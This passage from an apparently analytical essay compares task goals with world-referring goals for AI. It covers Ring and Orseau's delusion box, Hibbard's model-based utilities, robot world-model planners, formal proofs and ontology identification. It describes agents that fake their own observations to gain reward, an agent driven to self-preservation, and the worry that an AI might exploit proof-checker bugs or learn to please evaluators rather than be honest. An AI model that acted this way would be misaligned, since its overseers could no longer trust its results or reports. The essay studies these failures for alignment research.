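Even if Wentworth is right about human values, it doesn't follow that an AI's goal must concern the world. A thermometer is useful to a doctor who cares about patients, even though it has no goal about them. A defender of task goals can say that a person should choose the task, look at the answer and decide what to do with it. The oncologist never has to define "patient" for the optimiser, because she can examine patients herself. The argument for world-referring goals therefore needs the further premise that people can't or won't choose the tasks, look at the answers and decide how to use them.

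Demski accepts that the pointers problem arises for designers who want to load human values into a system and says that approaches that don't model humans deserve more work. Wentworth also makes an exception for AI that only imitates people.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) shows how far designers might take the idea. It describes Scientist AI, a system built around a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed body of data. The data record most sources as claims that somebody made, so "the minister said the dam is safe" doesn't count as "the dam is safe". Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it. Separate, auditable code turns predictions into actions and withholds any output predicted to raise the risk of harm too far.

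The predictor would contain a great deal of information about the world and, if the design works, have no goals about how the world turns out. But the design still has to refer to the world, because somebody has to say what counts as harm, and the system has to interpret those words as the speaker meant them.

Pointing by hand works best when the task model contains everything the person wants, as it does for a mathematician who wants a valid proof. It also works when people can test the answer against the world in ways the optimiser didn't search over. The warehouse manager can open some cartons, and a clinical trial will catch many drugs that work only in simulated cells. Mistakes need to show up soon and be small enough to survive.

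### When people can't do it

Strong search makes tests less reliable even if the optimiser deceives nobody. Suppose a library holds ten million compounds, of which only 1,010 pass every test. Ten of these are safe cures, and the other thousand cause a fatal disease twenty years later. A chemist who tries a hundred compounds at random has about a 1% chance of finding any that pass. An optimiser that searches the whole library will find them all, and if it picks one of them at random, the chance that it picks a harmful one is about 99%. Its goal is entirely about the task, and the harm arises because nobody running the tests can see which compounds will cause the disease.

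The oncologist might ask a better-informed AI about that variable. Friedl, Ward and colleagues examine this option in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers have no measurements of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun shone. They can train the AI on questions whose answers they know, and hope it will be honest about the rest.

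As long as the evaluators are right, an honest AI behaves identically to one that gives whatever answer they would mark as correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest one, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how often training would go wrong, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the system's internals.

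Friedl and colleagues say their results also cover non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues hope separating claims from facts in the data will stop their predictor from learning to predict what people would say. They have set out the requirements for that separation but not an algorithm that meets them.

People may also lack the time to do the pointing. A manager can read one proposed vent setting a day, but not a thousand a second, and in a closed loop nobody reads them. Whoever set the task then has to anticipate what they would have noticed along the way. The warehouse's designers would have needed to think of plastic wrap before any arrived.

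A system with a goal about the world would be most useful in these cases, but it may not be possible to build one, because the same obstacles make its goal hard to specify. Developers who can't check whether a drug will harm people in twenty years also can't directly reward a system for caring about that harm. They could look for a way to read the variable that represents the harm from the system's own model, or they could leave such tasks alone until they have a better test.

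## The middle position: goals computed from the system's own model of the world

A model-based goal is a compromise between a task goal and a goal about the world. The programmers of the drug search wrote their model by hand, which designers using a model-based goal don't have to do. The score still comes from inside the computer, but new observations keep correcting the model, so a plan that scores well has a fair chance of working in the world.

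Researchers developed this idea partly to fix a problem with goals computed from observations.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what a very capable agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. They placed an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, between the agent and its surroundings. At each step the surroundings produce an observation, oᵉ, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ), where d is a small program that the agent writes as part of its action. At first d passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can make it show anything, as a person could tape a photograph over a camera lens.

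Ring and Orseau compared four variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful here because nobody can blame its behaviour on poor reasoning.

| Agent | What it seeks | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | High reward signals | Yes, to set its reward to 1 at every step |
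| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a target, as soon as possible | Yes, if the box can show them sooner than work can produce them |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to show itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, because it learns little from output it wrote itself |

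Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent thinks the box exists with probability p, and expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. The goal-seeking agent will use the box at a lower probability, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If honest work takes ten steps and the box can show the target in three, it will use the box once p exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

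Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems. The arguments assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists, and that using the box doesn't endanger the agent. In the second half of the paper, they drop the assumption about danger and let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It fakes its reward but keeps watching for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder time because they must also replace their other observations, so they can't see threats coming.

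Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for general AI. That is an odd recommendation for anyone who needs a job done, because such an agent might learn a great deal about damp in a warehouse without drying any of the cartons.

### Hibbard's proposal

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard looks for a remedy that would work for ordinary goals, starting from how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges from this that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what he sees, but not what he believes about the dogs. He cares about their welfare, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make his beliefs about them wrong.

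Hibbard turned this into a procedure for an artificial agent:

1. During a training period, the agent explores and records its history, *h*, of actions and observations.
2. It looks for the program, q₀, that best explains the history. This is the program that maximises P(*h* | q) · ρ(q), where ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|) and |q| is the program's length. Each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability, so the agent favours short explanations.
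3. It searches q₀ for a structure that matches the designers' description of what they care about.
4. It usually can't observe that structure directly, so it works out how probable each possible history of the model's internal states, *z*, is in light of *h*. It then averages the utility over those possibilities:

u(*h*) = Σ_z P(*z* | *h*, q₀) · u_q₀(*h*, *z*)

Suppose the warehouse system estimates from its readings that the stock is 80% likely to be dry, and the designers assign a utility of 1 to dry stock and 0 to damp stock. The expected utility is then 0.8. Tying drying gel around the sensor wouldn't raise it, as long as the system's model shows that the gel changes only the reading.

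Matching the description to the model is possible only if designers know something about the environment in advance. In chess they know everything, so they can write the goal directly into a model they supply. In a completely unknown environment, they couldn't define a model-based goal. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes. For example, designers could give an agent the goal that John Smith is healthy, and the agent would have to find both John Smith and health in the model it had learned. If it found no match, it would fail or keep learning. Hibbard assumed that algorithms could do the matching but didn't describe them. This is a large assumption because it includes solving much of the pointers problem.

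### A world of three switches

Hibbard's first example has three hidden switches, s, r and v. At each step, r takes s's previous value, and v takes r's previous value. With probability 0.99, s turns on if exactly one of r and v was on in the previous step, and otherwise turns off. In the remaining 1% of cases it does the opposite. The agent gets readings of s and v but not r, and it has a delusion box that lets it replace both readings with values of its choice. At each step it guesses r, scoring 1 if right and 0 if not.

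The designers can't name r in the goal because they write the goal before the agent has learned a model. Instead, they refer to the variable in the environment that the agent doesn't observe. During training, the agent sees a pattern that repeats every seven steps, apart from an occasional slip. Two switches have only four joint settings, so they can't produce a seven-step cycle. The shortest model that fits the pattern has a third switch, which matches the designers' description.

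After training, the value of a guess is the model's probability that the guess is right. While the agent is watching, it can be certain, because r now equals what s was one step ago. If it turned on the box, it would have to work out r from its last real readings, and s might slip at any step without the agent knowing. It would be right about 96% of the time seven steps after its last look, 72% after 70 steps, and 51% after 350, which is close to chance. The agent's model predicts this drop in accuracy, so the agent doesn't turn on the box.

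In another of Hibbard's examples, the agent can see the switch that matters. The switch keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent scores 1 when its action matches the switch's value at the next step. It can predict that value three times out of four and has to guess the other time, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it left the box on, it would average 0.5.

If the designers had instead compared the action with the agent's *reading* of the switch, the agent could have used the box to display whatever matched its action and scored 1 every time.

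| What the action must match | Average while watching | Average with the box on |
|---|---|---|
| The reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch, as the model represents it | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The two goals give the same score until the agent discovers the box, so designers couldn't tell from the agent's earlier record which goal it had.

Hibbard offers these cases as demonstrations, not as a proof about all such agents. The agent protects its senses only because it can use the information they provide. As he notes, an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world would lose nothing by blinding itself. An agent that could do nothing about damp would also have no reason to monitor it. Both examples are also unusually easy, because the agent only guesses at the switches and can't change them.

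He does prove that an agent of this general kind wouldn't replace its utility function with an easier one. It would judge the change by its present function, much as the agent in Everitt and colleagues' paper scores futures with its current settings. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement, and that nothing outside the agent can read or alter its program.

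Even an agent that never deceives itself can have a bad model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) considers agents that learn their goals from human values. These agents might do well by making people easier to please. Hibbard's remedy is to judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, such as before the agent acted, though somebody would still have to choose that other time.

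### Robots that plan towards a picture

Roboticists now use a related kind of goal to control real machines. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta trained in two stages. In the first, the researchers hid parts of video clips and trained a network to predict a *representation* of the missing parts rather than their pixels. The representation is a long list of numbers that a component called the encoder computes from the video. The training data included more than a million hours of internet video.

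The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network, the predictor, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor learned how the representation changes when the arm moves. The videos included failures as well as successes, and the training used no rewards or labels for what the arm was meant to do.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the finished result. The encoder converts it into a target, z_g. The system then scores a possible sequence of moves, a₁ to a_T, by the distance

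‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here *s* is the position of the gripper, *z* encodes what the camera shows now, and P is the predictor's forecast after the moves. The forecast and the target are both lists of numbers, and the bars mean the system adds up the absolute differences between them. For lists of only two numbers, a forecast of (0.2, 0.9) and a target of (0.3, 0.5) would give a distance of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The real lists have about 360,000 numbers. The planner samples hundreds of sequences of moves, samples again around the best ones, and repeats. The robot runs in a closed loop, making only the first move of the winning plan before it looks and plans again.

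Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that didn't appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model they had trained to imitate demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

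People helped the robot with the pick-and-place tasks by giving it three pictures, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The system switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

A successor does not use the intermediate pictures. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a picture of the final state, the largest predictor succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place trials. Another model, which followed written instructions, succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but never completed a lift. The comparison is loose because the two models had different instructions and training.

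In their simulated pushing task, the arm starts and finishes in the same position, so the goal picture differs from the starting scene only in the object's location. No model succeeded with less than about 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly a hundred times the amount at which models began to succeed at moving the arm to a target. A planner can't use a goal about an object until its model can predict what happens to objects.

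*Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects and reports an 86.1% success rate on a set of robot-arm tasks, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's model. On tasks that involved placing an object, the success rates were 76.7% and 0%. The representation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since V-JEPA 2.1 reached 58.3% overall when the researchers replaced only its predictor. *D-JEPA* (2026) compares plans from its decision-aligned model with plans from the unaligned one in two grasping cases. In each case, both plans started from the same state, and only the aligned plan completed the grasp.

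These robots compute their goals from internal states and still pick up real cups, which is good evidence that an internal goal can direct a system at its surroundings. But they are still vulnerable to the delusion box. They score the camera's view, so a photograph of the finished scene held in front of the lens could bring the distance to the goal close to zero, just as a video of a bridge could satisfy the recogniser. V-JEPA 2's planner has little chance of finding this trick, because it chooses among arm movements of at most about 13 centimetres and its training videos are unlikely to show anything similar. To get the protection in Hibbard's examples, designers would have to score the cup's predicted position instead of the scene's predicted appearance.

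### LeCun's case for built-in objectives

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the researchers behind V-JEPA 2, has made goals of this kind central to his plan for AI in general. According to *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (Wollowski, 2024), a set of course slides on LeCun's position paper of the same name, he wants machines that act on "intrinsic objectives" rather than on fixed programs or external supervision and rewards.

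In LeCun's (2022) design, a perception module estimates the state of the world and a world model predicts future states. A cost module computes the "discomfort" of each predicted state, and an actor searches for actions that minimize this discomfort. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the cost module combines an intrinsic cost, which designers hard-wire and training can't change, with a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. A configurator module adjusts the rest of the system for the task at hand.

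LeCun thinks that a system should predict what its actions will do before it takes them. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that choosing actions without being able to predict their effects works very badly and "might be dangerous". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says that systems should be controllable and safe "by design not by fine-tuning", unlike large language models, which he says rely on fine-tuning. LeCun (2024) lists the same requirement alongside world models, persistent memory and planning. Smith (2025) reported that LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, aims to build systems with these features.

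The argument has force. Fine-tuning makes bad behaviour less likely, but it may not cover every situation. A planner that optimises an objective will reject any plan it predicts will cross a forbidden line, as long as the objective penalises crossing heavily enough and a better plan exists. Designers can also change the objective without retraining the world model, as the roboticists did every time they supplied a new photograph.

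However, the cost applies only to what the model predicts. If the model is wrong about a plan's effects, or the cost formula leaves out a kind of harm, the planner can do damage while computing very little discomfort. A bystander's distress is harder to write into an intrinsic cost than a low battery is. The cost also stays fixed while the world model keeps learning, so it could stop measuring what its designers meant if the model's concepts change.

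### What the model leaves out

A goal computed from a model can depend only on what the model represents. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. Whoever trains the model therefore limits the goals that anyone can later define on it.

MuZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2019, shows how severe the limit could be. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without programmers giving it the rules. One network turns the board or screen into a hidden state, and another predicts how that state changes after each possible move. From the hidden state, MuZero predicts the immediate reward, the total reward to come and the moves its search would favour. Training corrects only these predictions, so the hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board or hold enough information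 to reconstruct it.

This costs little in Go, where almost any stone can affect who wins and the designers want nothing except a win. It matters much more if somebody later wants something that the reward didn't measure. Suppose the engineers train a warehouse system in this way, with the humidity reading as its reward. In situation x₁ the cartons are dry. In situation x₂ they are wet, but sealed in plastic, so the sensor gives the same readings whatever the system does with the vents. The encoder, φ, can give both situations the same hidden state without making a single error in training. Then, for any goal *u* computed from the hidden state,

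*u*(φ(x₁)) = *u*(φ(x₂))

No choice of *u* can make the system prefer dry cartons to wet ones. The engineers would have to retrain the model. They might be lucky and find the information already there, since networks often keep more than their training requires, but they couldn't count on it.

Learning from video without reward keeps much more but still leaves things out. Assran and colleagues designed their method to ignore details that are hard to predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, and they acknowledge that what the representation encodes limits what the system can do. Ignoring leaves is usually sensible, but a hairline crack in a cup may be just as hard to predict, and the cup's owner might care about it a lot.

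Hibbard's agent has the same limitation. It discovers the hidden switch r only because r affects the readings of the other two. If there were a fourth switch that affected nothing the agent sees, the agent's model wouldn't include it, because including it would make the program longer without explaining anything. If the designers cared about the fourth switch and asked for "the variable that the agent doesn't observe", the agent would find r, report no error and pursue the wrong goal. The designers could prevent this by giving the agent observations that depend on the fourth switch, just as the warehouse engineers could open some sealed cartons, but they would have to know that the switch mattered before the agent learned its model.

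## Whether task goals are cheaper to specify

Hibbard's designers could protect the fourth switch only if they knew in advance that it mattered. Task goals need similar foresight, because whoever writes the model decides what goes into it. Defenders of task goals argue that specifying one, including its model, is still easier than defining a goal about the world. Writing the formula is only part of that work, so the drug search supports their claim less clearly than its one-line formula suggests.

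### Four costs

To get something useful from a task goal, people have to build the task model, write the scoring rule, check the answer and apply it. In the warehouse, they would simulate the air flow, define "dry" for a simulated carton, test the recommended vent settings on real stock and set the vents. A world-referring goal would change how this work is divided between people and the system.

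| Work | Task goal | World-referring goal |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | People write or train a bounded model | The system learns a much larger one |
| Writing the score | People define it over the model's variables | People must say what in the world it refers to, and keep that fixed as the model changes |
| Checking | People test each answer, and the model's fit to the world | People must establish that the system has the goal they meant |
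| Carrying the answer back | People do it every time | The system acts for itself |

If a system had a goal about the world, people would therefore not have to translate between the task and the world, and they could skip much of the modelling. But they would have to solve the pointers problem and find out what the system is actually aiming at.

Applying the answer in the real world can be most of the work. One commenter under *Using computers to find a cure* asked about AI that would produce a cancer cure and deliver it to everyone who needs it, and finding a good molecule is only a small part of that. The author replied that dry runs on a model are easy, but getting an optimiser's output to change the real world takes great effort. The author also proposed the sensible limit that specifying a goal can't be much more work than getting the result some other way.

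Task goals also take work for each new task, while a goal about the world would take most of its work up front. Suppose each new warehouse task takes 30 hours of modelling, checking and carrying, and giving a system a reliable goal about the stock would take 3,000 hours. The goal about the stock would save time after 100 tasks. These numbers are invented, and nobody currently knows how to give a system such a reliable goal, however long they spend on it. But a company with thousands of varied tasks has more reason to want one than a company with a single task.

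The commenter who proposed the AI that uses outside resources to find a proof thought its goal might be short to write, given a simple mathematical rule for how likely each possible world is. The author replied that the AI would then have to search over an enormous model starting from physics below the level of quarks, so the goal could take far too much computation to pursue.

### Formal mathematics

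Mathematicians can keep all four burdens unusually light. Many now write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and share definitions in a library called Mathlib. Lean supplies the task model, and the score is whether the checker accepts a proof of a given statement.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the line with real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, there was no accompanying paper, only Lean source code, which ran to 17 million lines.

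Nobody had to write a score for the occasion. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on a project that had already produced a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement.
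2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several separately written proof checkers had accepted it. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a further check on University of Waterloo servers. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second checker found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations. Five days after the original release, a group at Anthropic posted a version that also passed, with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

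Formal mathematics is a good case for task goals because none of these checks required anyone to understand the proof. They did take a lot of computing power, but that is easier to buy than good judgement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, ran out of memory when he tried to compile an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

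If people only want to know whether a theorem is true, they can use the answer with almost no further work, but mathematicians usually want to understand it too. Rubinstein's working guide to the proof reached 265 pages within two days, and it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. They describe a team working on the densest packing of spheres who tried to tidy up an AI-written formalisation they had received, then decided it was better to discard the code and start again. But they also say the Lean version of OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow left little doubt that the result was correct, even though they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

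Writing the score isn't always easy either. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The attempt lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any of Lean's natural numbers. Those include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and an optimiser would search forever for a proof.

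An expert spots that mistake at a glance, but some statements are far longer. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's system had proved it. OpenAI's large release of mathematics in October 2026 included about 290 papers with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

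The Riemann proof shows that a formal goal can be enough to define a very hard task. But Claude is a general-purpose model and a mathematician guided it, so the case doesn't show that a system able to represent only formal mathematics would have found the proof.

### Verified software

A program is a formal object, like a proof, but it runs on a physical machine for people who want something from it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

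The team saved a lot of work by basing the score on existing tests. All the libraries belong to a Google project that maintains *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many generated inputs and check for crashes. The team restated what each test checks as a mathematical property of the compiled program, and Claude tried to prove that the property holds for every permitted input, not just the ones a test generates.

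EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a guarantee that, for 239 entry points, the program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This is much stronger than passing a test but much weaker than working properly, since an image decoder that turned every photograph green could meet it.

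The guarantee holds within a model that has one thread, a fixed memory budget, a RISC-V processor and a description of how the Linux operating system behaves. Because the team works on compiled code, it doesn't have to trust the compiler, but people still have to trust the descriptions of the processor and of Linux, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V and notably harder to model, so the task model that is easier to specify describes fewer of the machines people own.

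Bugs can remain in whatever the model leaves out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run.

In *AlphaProof Code*, a Google DeepMind project, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind Signal's encrypted messaging. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules that people still have to get right. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but a careful reader who managed 200 lines an hour would still need 130 hours for the trusted part.

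AI can also help write specifications, but not yet reliably. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right model and the right property. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the evidence they cite comes from research benchmarks. In one study, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% kept the original meaning. In another, models' formal descriptions of real distributed systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

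Their clearest example starts from a mistaken line of algebra, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI translator turned the line into a formal statement and made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable and a checker would have accepted it.

Keles expects the difficulty to grow as software gets closer to its users. Correctness is fairly clear for a database, but a user interface is more like a car seat, whose designers have guidelines and customer demands to work from but no formula.

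### Work without a formula

Much paid work is like the car seat. The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge AI agents' work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other recent models.

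The agents work from a client's materials and instructions, and nobody writes a function that scores every possible result. This suggests that an AI can be useful without somebody first building a formal task model. Clients still have to specify what they want, but they do more of that at the end, when somebody has to look at the finished work and decide whether it is good enough.

Suppose a project takes a professional 20 hours and checking an agent's attempt takes 4. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and the professional redoes every failure from scratch, trying the agent first takes an average of

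4 + 20(1 − *p*) hours

At 2.5%, that is 23.5 hours, more than the 20 hours the work takes without the agent, while at 41.3% it is about 15.7 hours. The agent starts to save time when *p* passes 4/20, or 20%, which is the time spent checking divided by the time spent doing the work. If checking took as long as the work, even a perfect agent would save no time unless the client stopped checking.

The calculation assumes that the checker is always right. That's plausible for a logo or a floor plan, which a client can look at, but much less plausible for research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, random variation could move a score by about five percentage points either way, so 60%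 isn't far from guessing. In a rerun reported by Sarah Wang in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Humans, by the 77% estimate, would also disagree with the experts' labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The proofs and the TASTE scores fit that description well. The freelance results fit it less well, because agents went from failing almost every project to succeeding on two in five within about a year. This may be partly because "open-ended" covers two difficulties. A client may be unable to define a good animation in advance but still recognise one on sight, whereas the value of a safety proposal may not become clear until somebody has spent a year on it.

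A goal about the world wouldn't obviously be easier to specify for safety research. Developers can't reward a system for caring about results they can't judge, just as they can't reward it for caring about a drug's harm twenty years later.

### Why stronger search needs a better score

The library of ten million compounds showed that strong search makes tests less reliable. Strong search also makes the winner's score less reliable. To isolate this effect, suppose a task model scores drugs that are all equally good, and each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The optimiser picks the drug with the highest score, which is the one whose error raised its score the most.

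| Drugs searched | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24 |

In the earlier drug search, drug A beat drug B by 0.063, so errors of this size could easily reverse the result.

Real drugs differ in quality, and searching more of them usually helps. If their true quality also varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best-scoring of a million drugs would on average be 0.17 better than a typical one, while the best-scoring of a hundred would be only 0.09 better. But in both cases the measured improvement would be twice the real one. A company using the score to decide whether the drug is worth a trial would therefore overestimate its quality by an average of 0.17 after the larger search, compared with 0.09 after the smaller one.

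The programmers would have to cut the error from 0.05 to about 0.026 for a search of a million equally good drugs to overrate the winner no more than a search of a hundred does. If they did this by averaging independent measurements, they would need nearly four times as many for each drug. Retesting only the winner usually takes much less work. That works if the new test has different errors, as a laboratory test does. Running the same simulation again would repeat the error, because the error comes from the model.

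Formal proof largely avoids this problem. A checker makes no random errors, so a million failed attempts waste only computing time. A bug could still let a false proof through, and a strong search is more likely to find it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports a short spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers in 2026, as AI got better at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner hadn't seen an agent try this without being asked, but still built one of the verified checkers that later accepted the Riemann proof.

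A system with a goal about the world would also face selection error, since it too would rank plans by imperfect estimates. But it would have its own reason to test the top-ranked plan, whereas with a task goal, someone has to remember to order that test and provide the resources for it.

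## What happens to a goal when the system's concepts change

Retesting a winning drug catches errors in its score only while "healthy cell" still means what it did when the programmers wrote the formula. If researchers discover that one kind of healthy cell is really two kinds with different jobs, the formula has no rule for counting them. People who write a task model by hand can revise the model and the formula together, but a system that learns its own model may change its concepts when nobody is there to revise the goal. The problem of keeping the goal tied to the same external facts through such a change is called ontology identification. The standard example is a machine that makes diamonds.

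### The diamond maximiser

The example comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*. Yudkowsky founded Arbital, an online reference project on AI safety, and wrote the article, according to Pärnpuu (2016) in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*. The goal is deliberately much simpler than human happiness. It concerns the amount of diamond in a universe, defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, so any failure comes from how the designers defined its goal, not from slow reasoning.

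Suppose the designers start with AIXI, the theoretical agent that Ring and Orseau gave a delusion box. AIXI predicts its inputs by considering every program that could be generating them. The designers can interpret only each program's output, which they compare with the bits from AIXI's webcam, and nothing inside the program is labelled. One successful program might model the room atom by atom in an unknown format. Another might simulate a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and has some incentive to predict what AIXI will see. To count diamonds using the second program, a formula would have to find the civilisation and decode its members' thoughts to find their estimate of the diamonds around AIXI. No known formula works for every such program. If the designers asked for pictures of diamonds instead, AIXI could use a delusion box to feed itself those pictures.

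An obvious repair is to allow only hypotheses that the designers can read. In a thought experiment on Arbital, designers try this before anyone has discovered the atomic nucleus. Their agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. Each carbon atom has the label 6 and a list of the atoms it is bonded to, so the designers can measure the amount of diamond by counting the atoms labeled 6 that are bonded to exactly four others labeled 6. This method works in every universe the agent can consider.

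AIXI-atomic can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms, and the real universe isn't one of them. When it sees the results of nuclear experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. Arbital leaves open what the agent would do, but the diamonds its designers had in mind no longer affect its score.

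Widening the agent's beliefs wouldn't fix this on its own. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it lives in a universe of quarks, but its formula still counts only indivisible carbon atoms. Plan A would make a million tonnes of diamond in the quark universe. Plan B would make one gram in the unlikely event that carbon is indivisible. Plan A scores zero either way, while plan B has an expected score of 0.001 grams, so the agent chooses B. Its choices depend entirely on a possibility it has almost ruled out, even though its beliefs are excellent.

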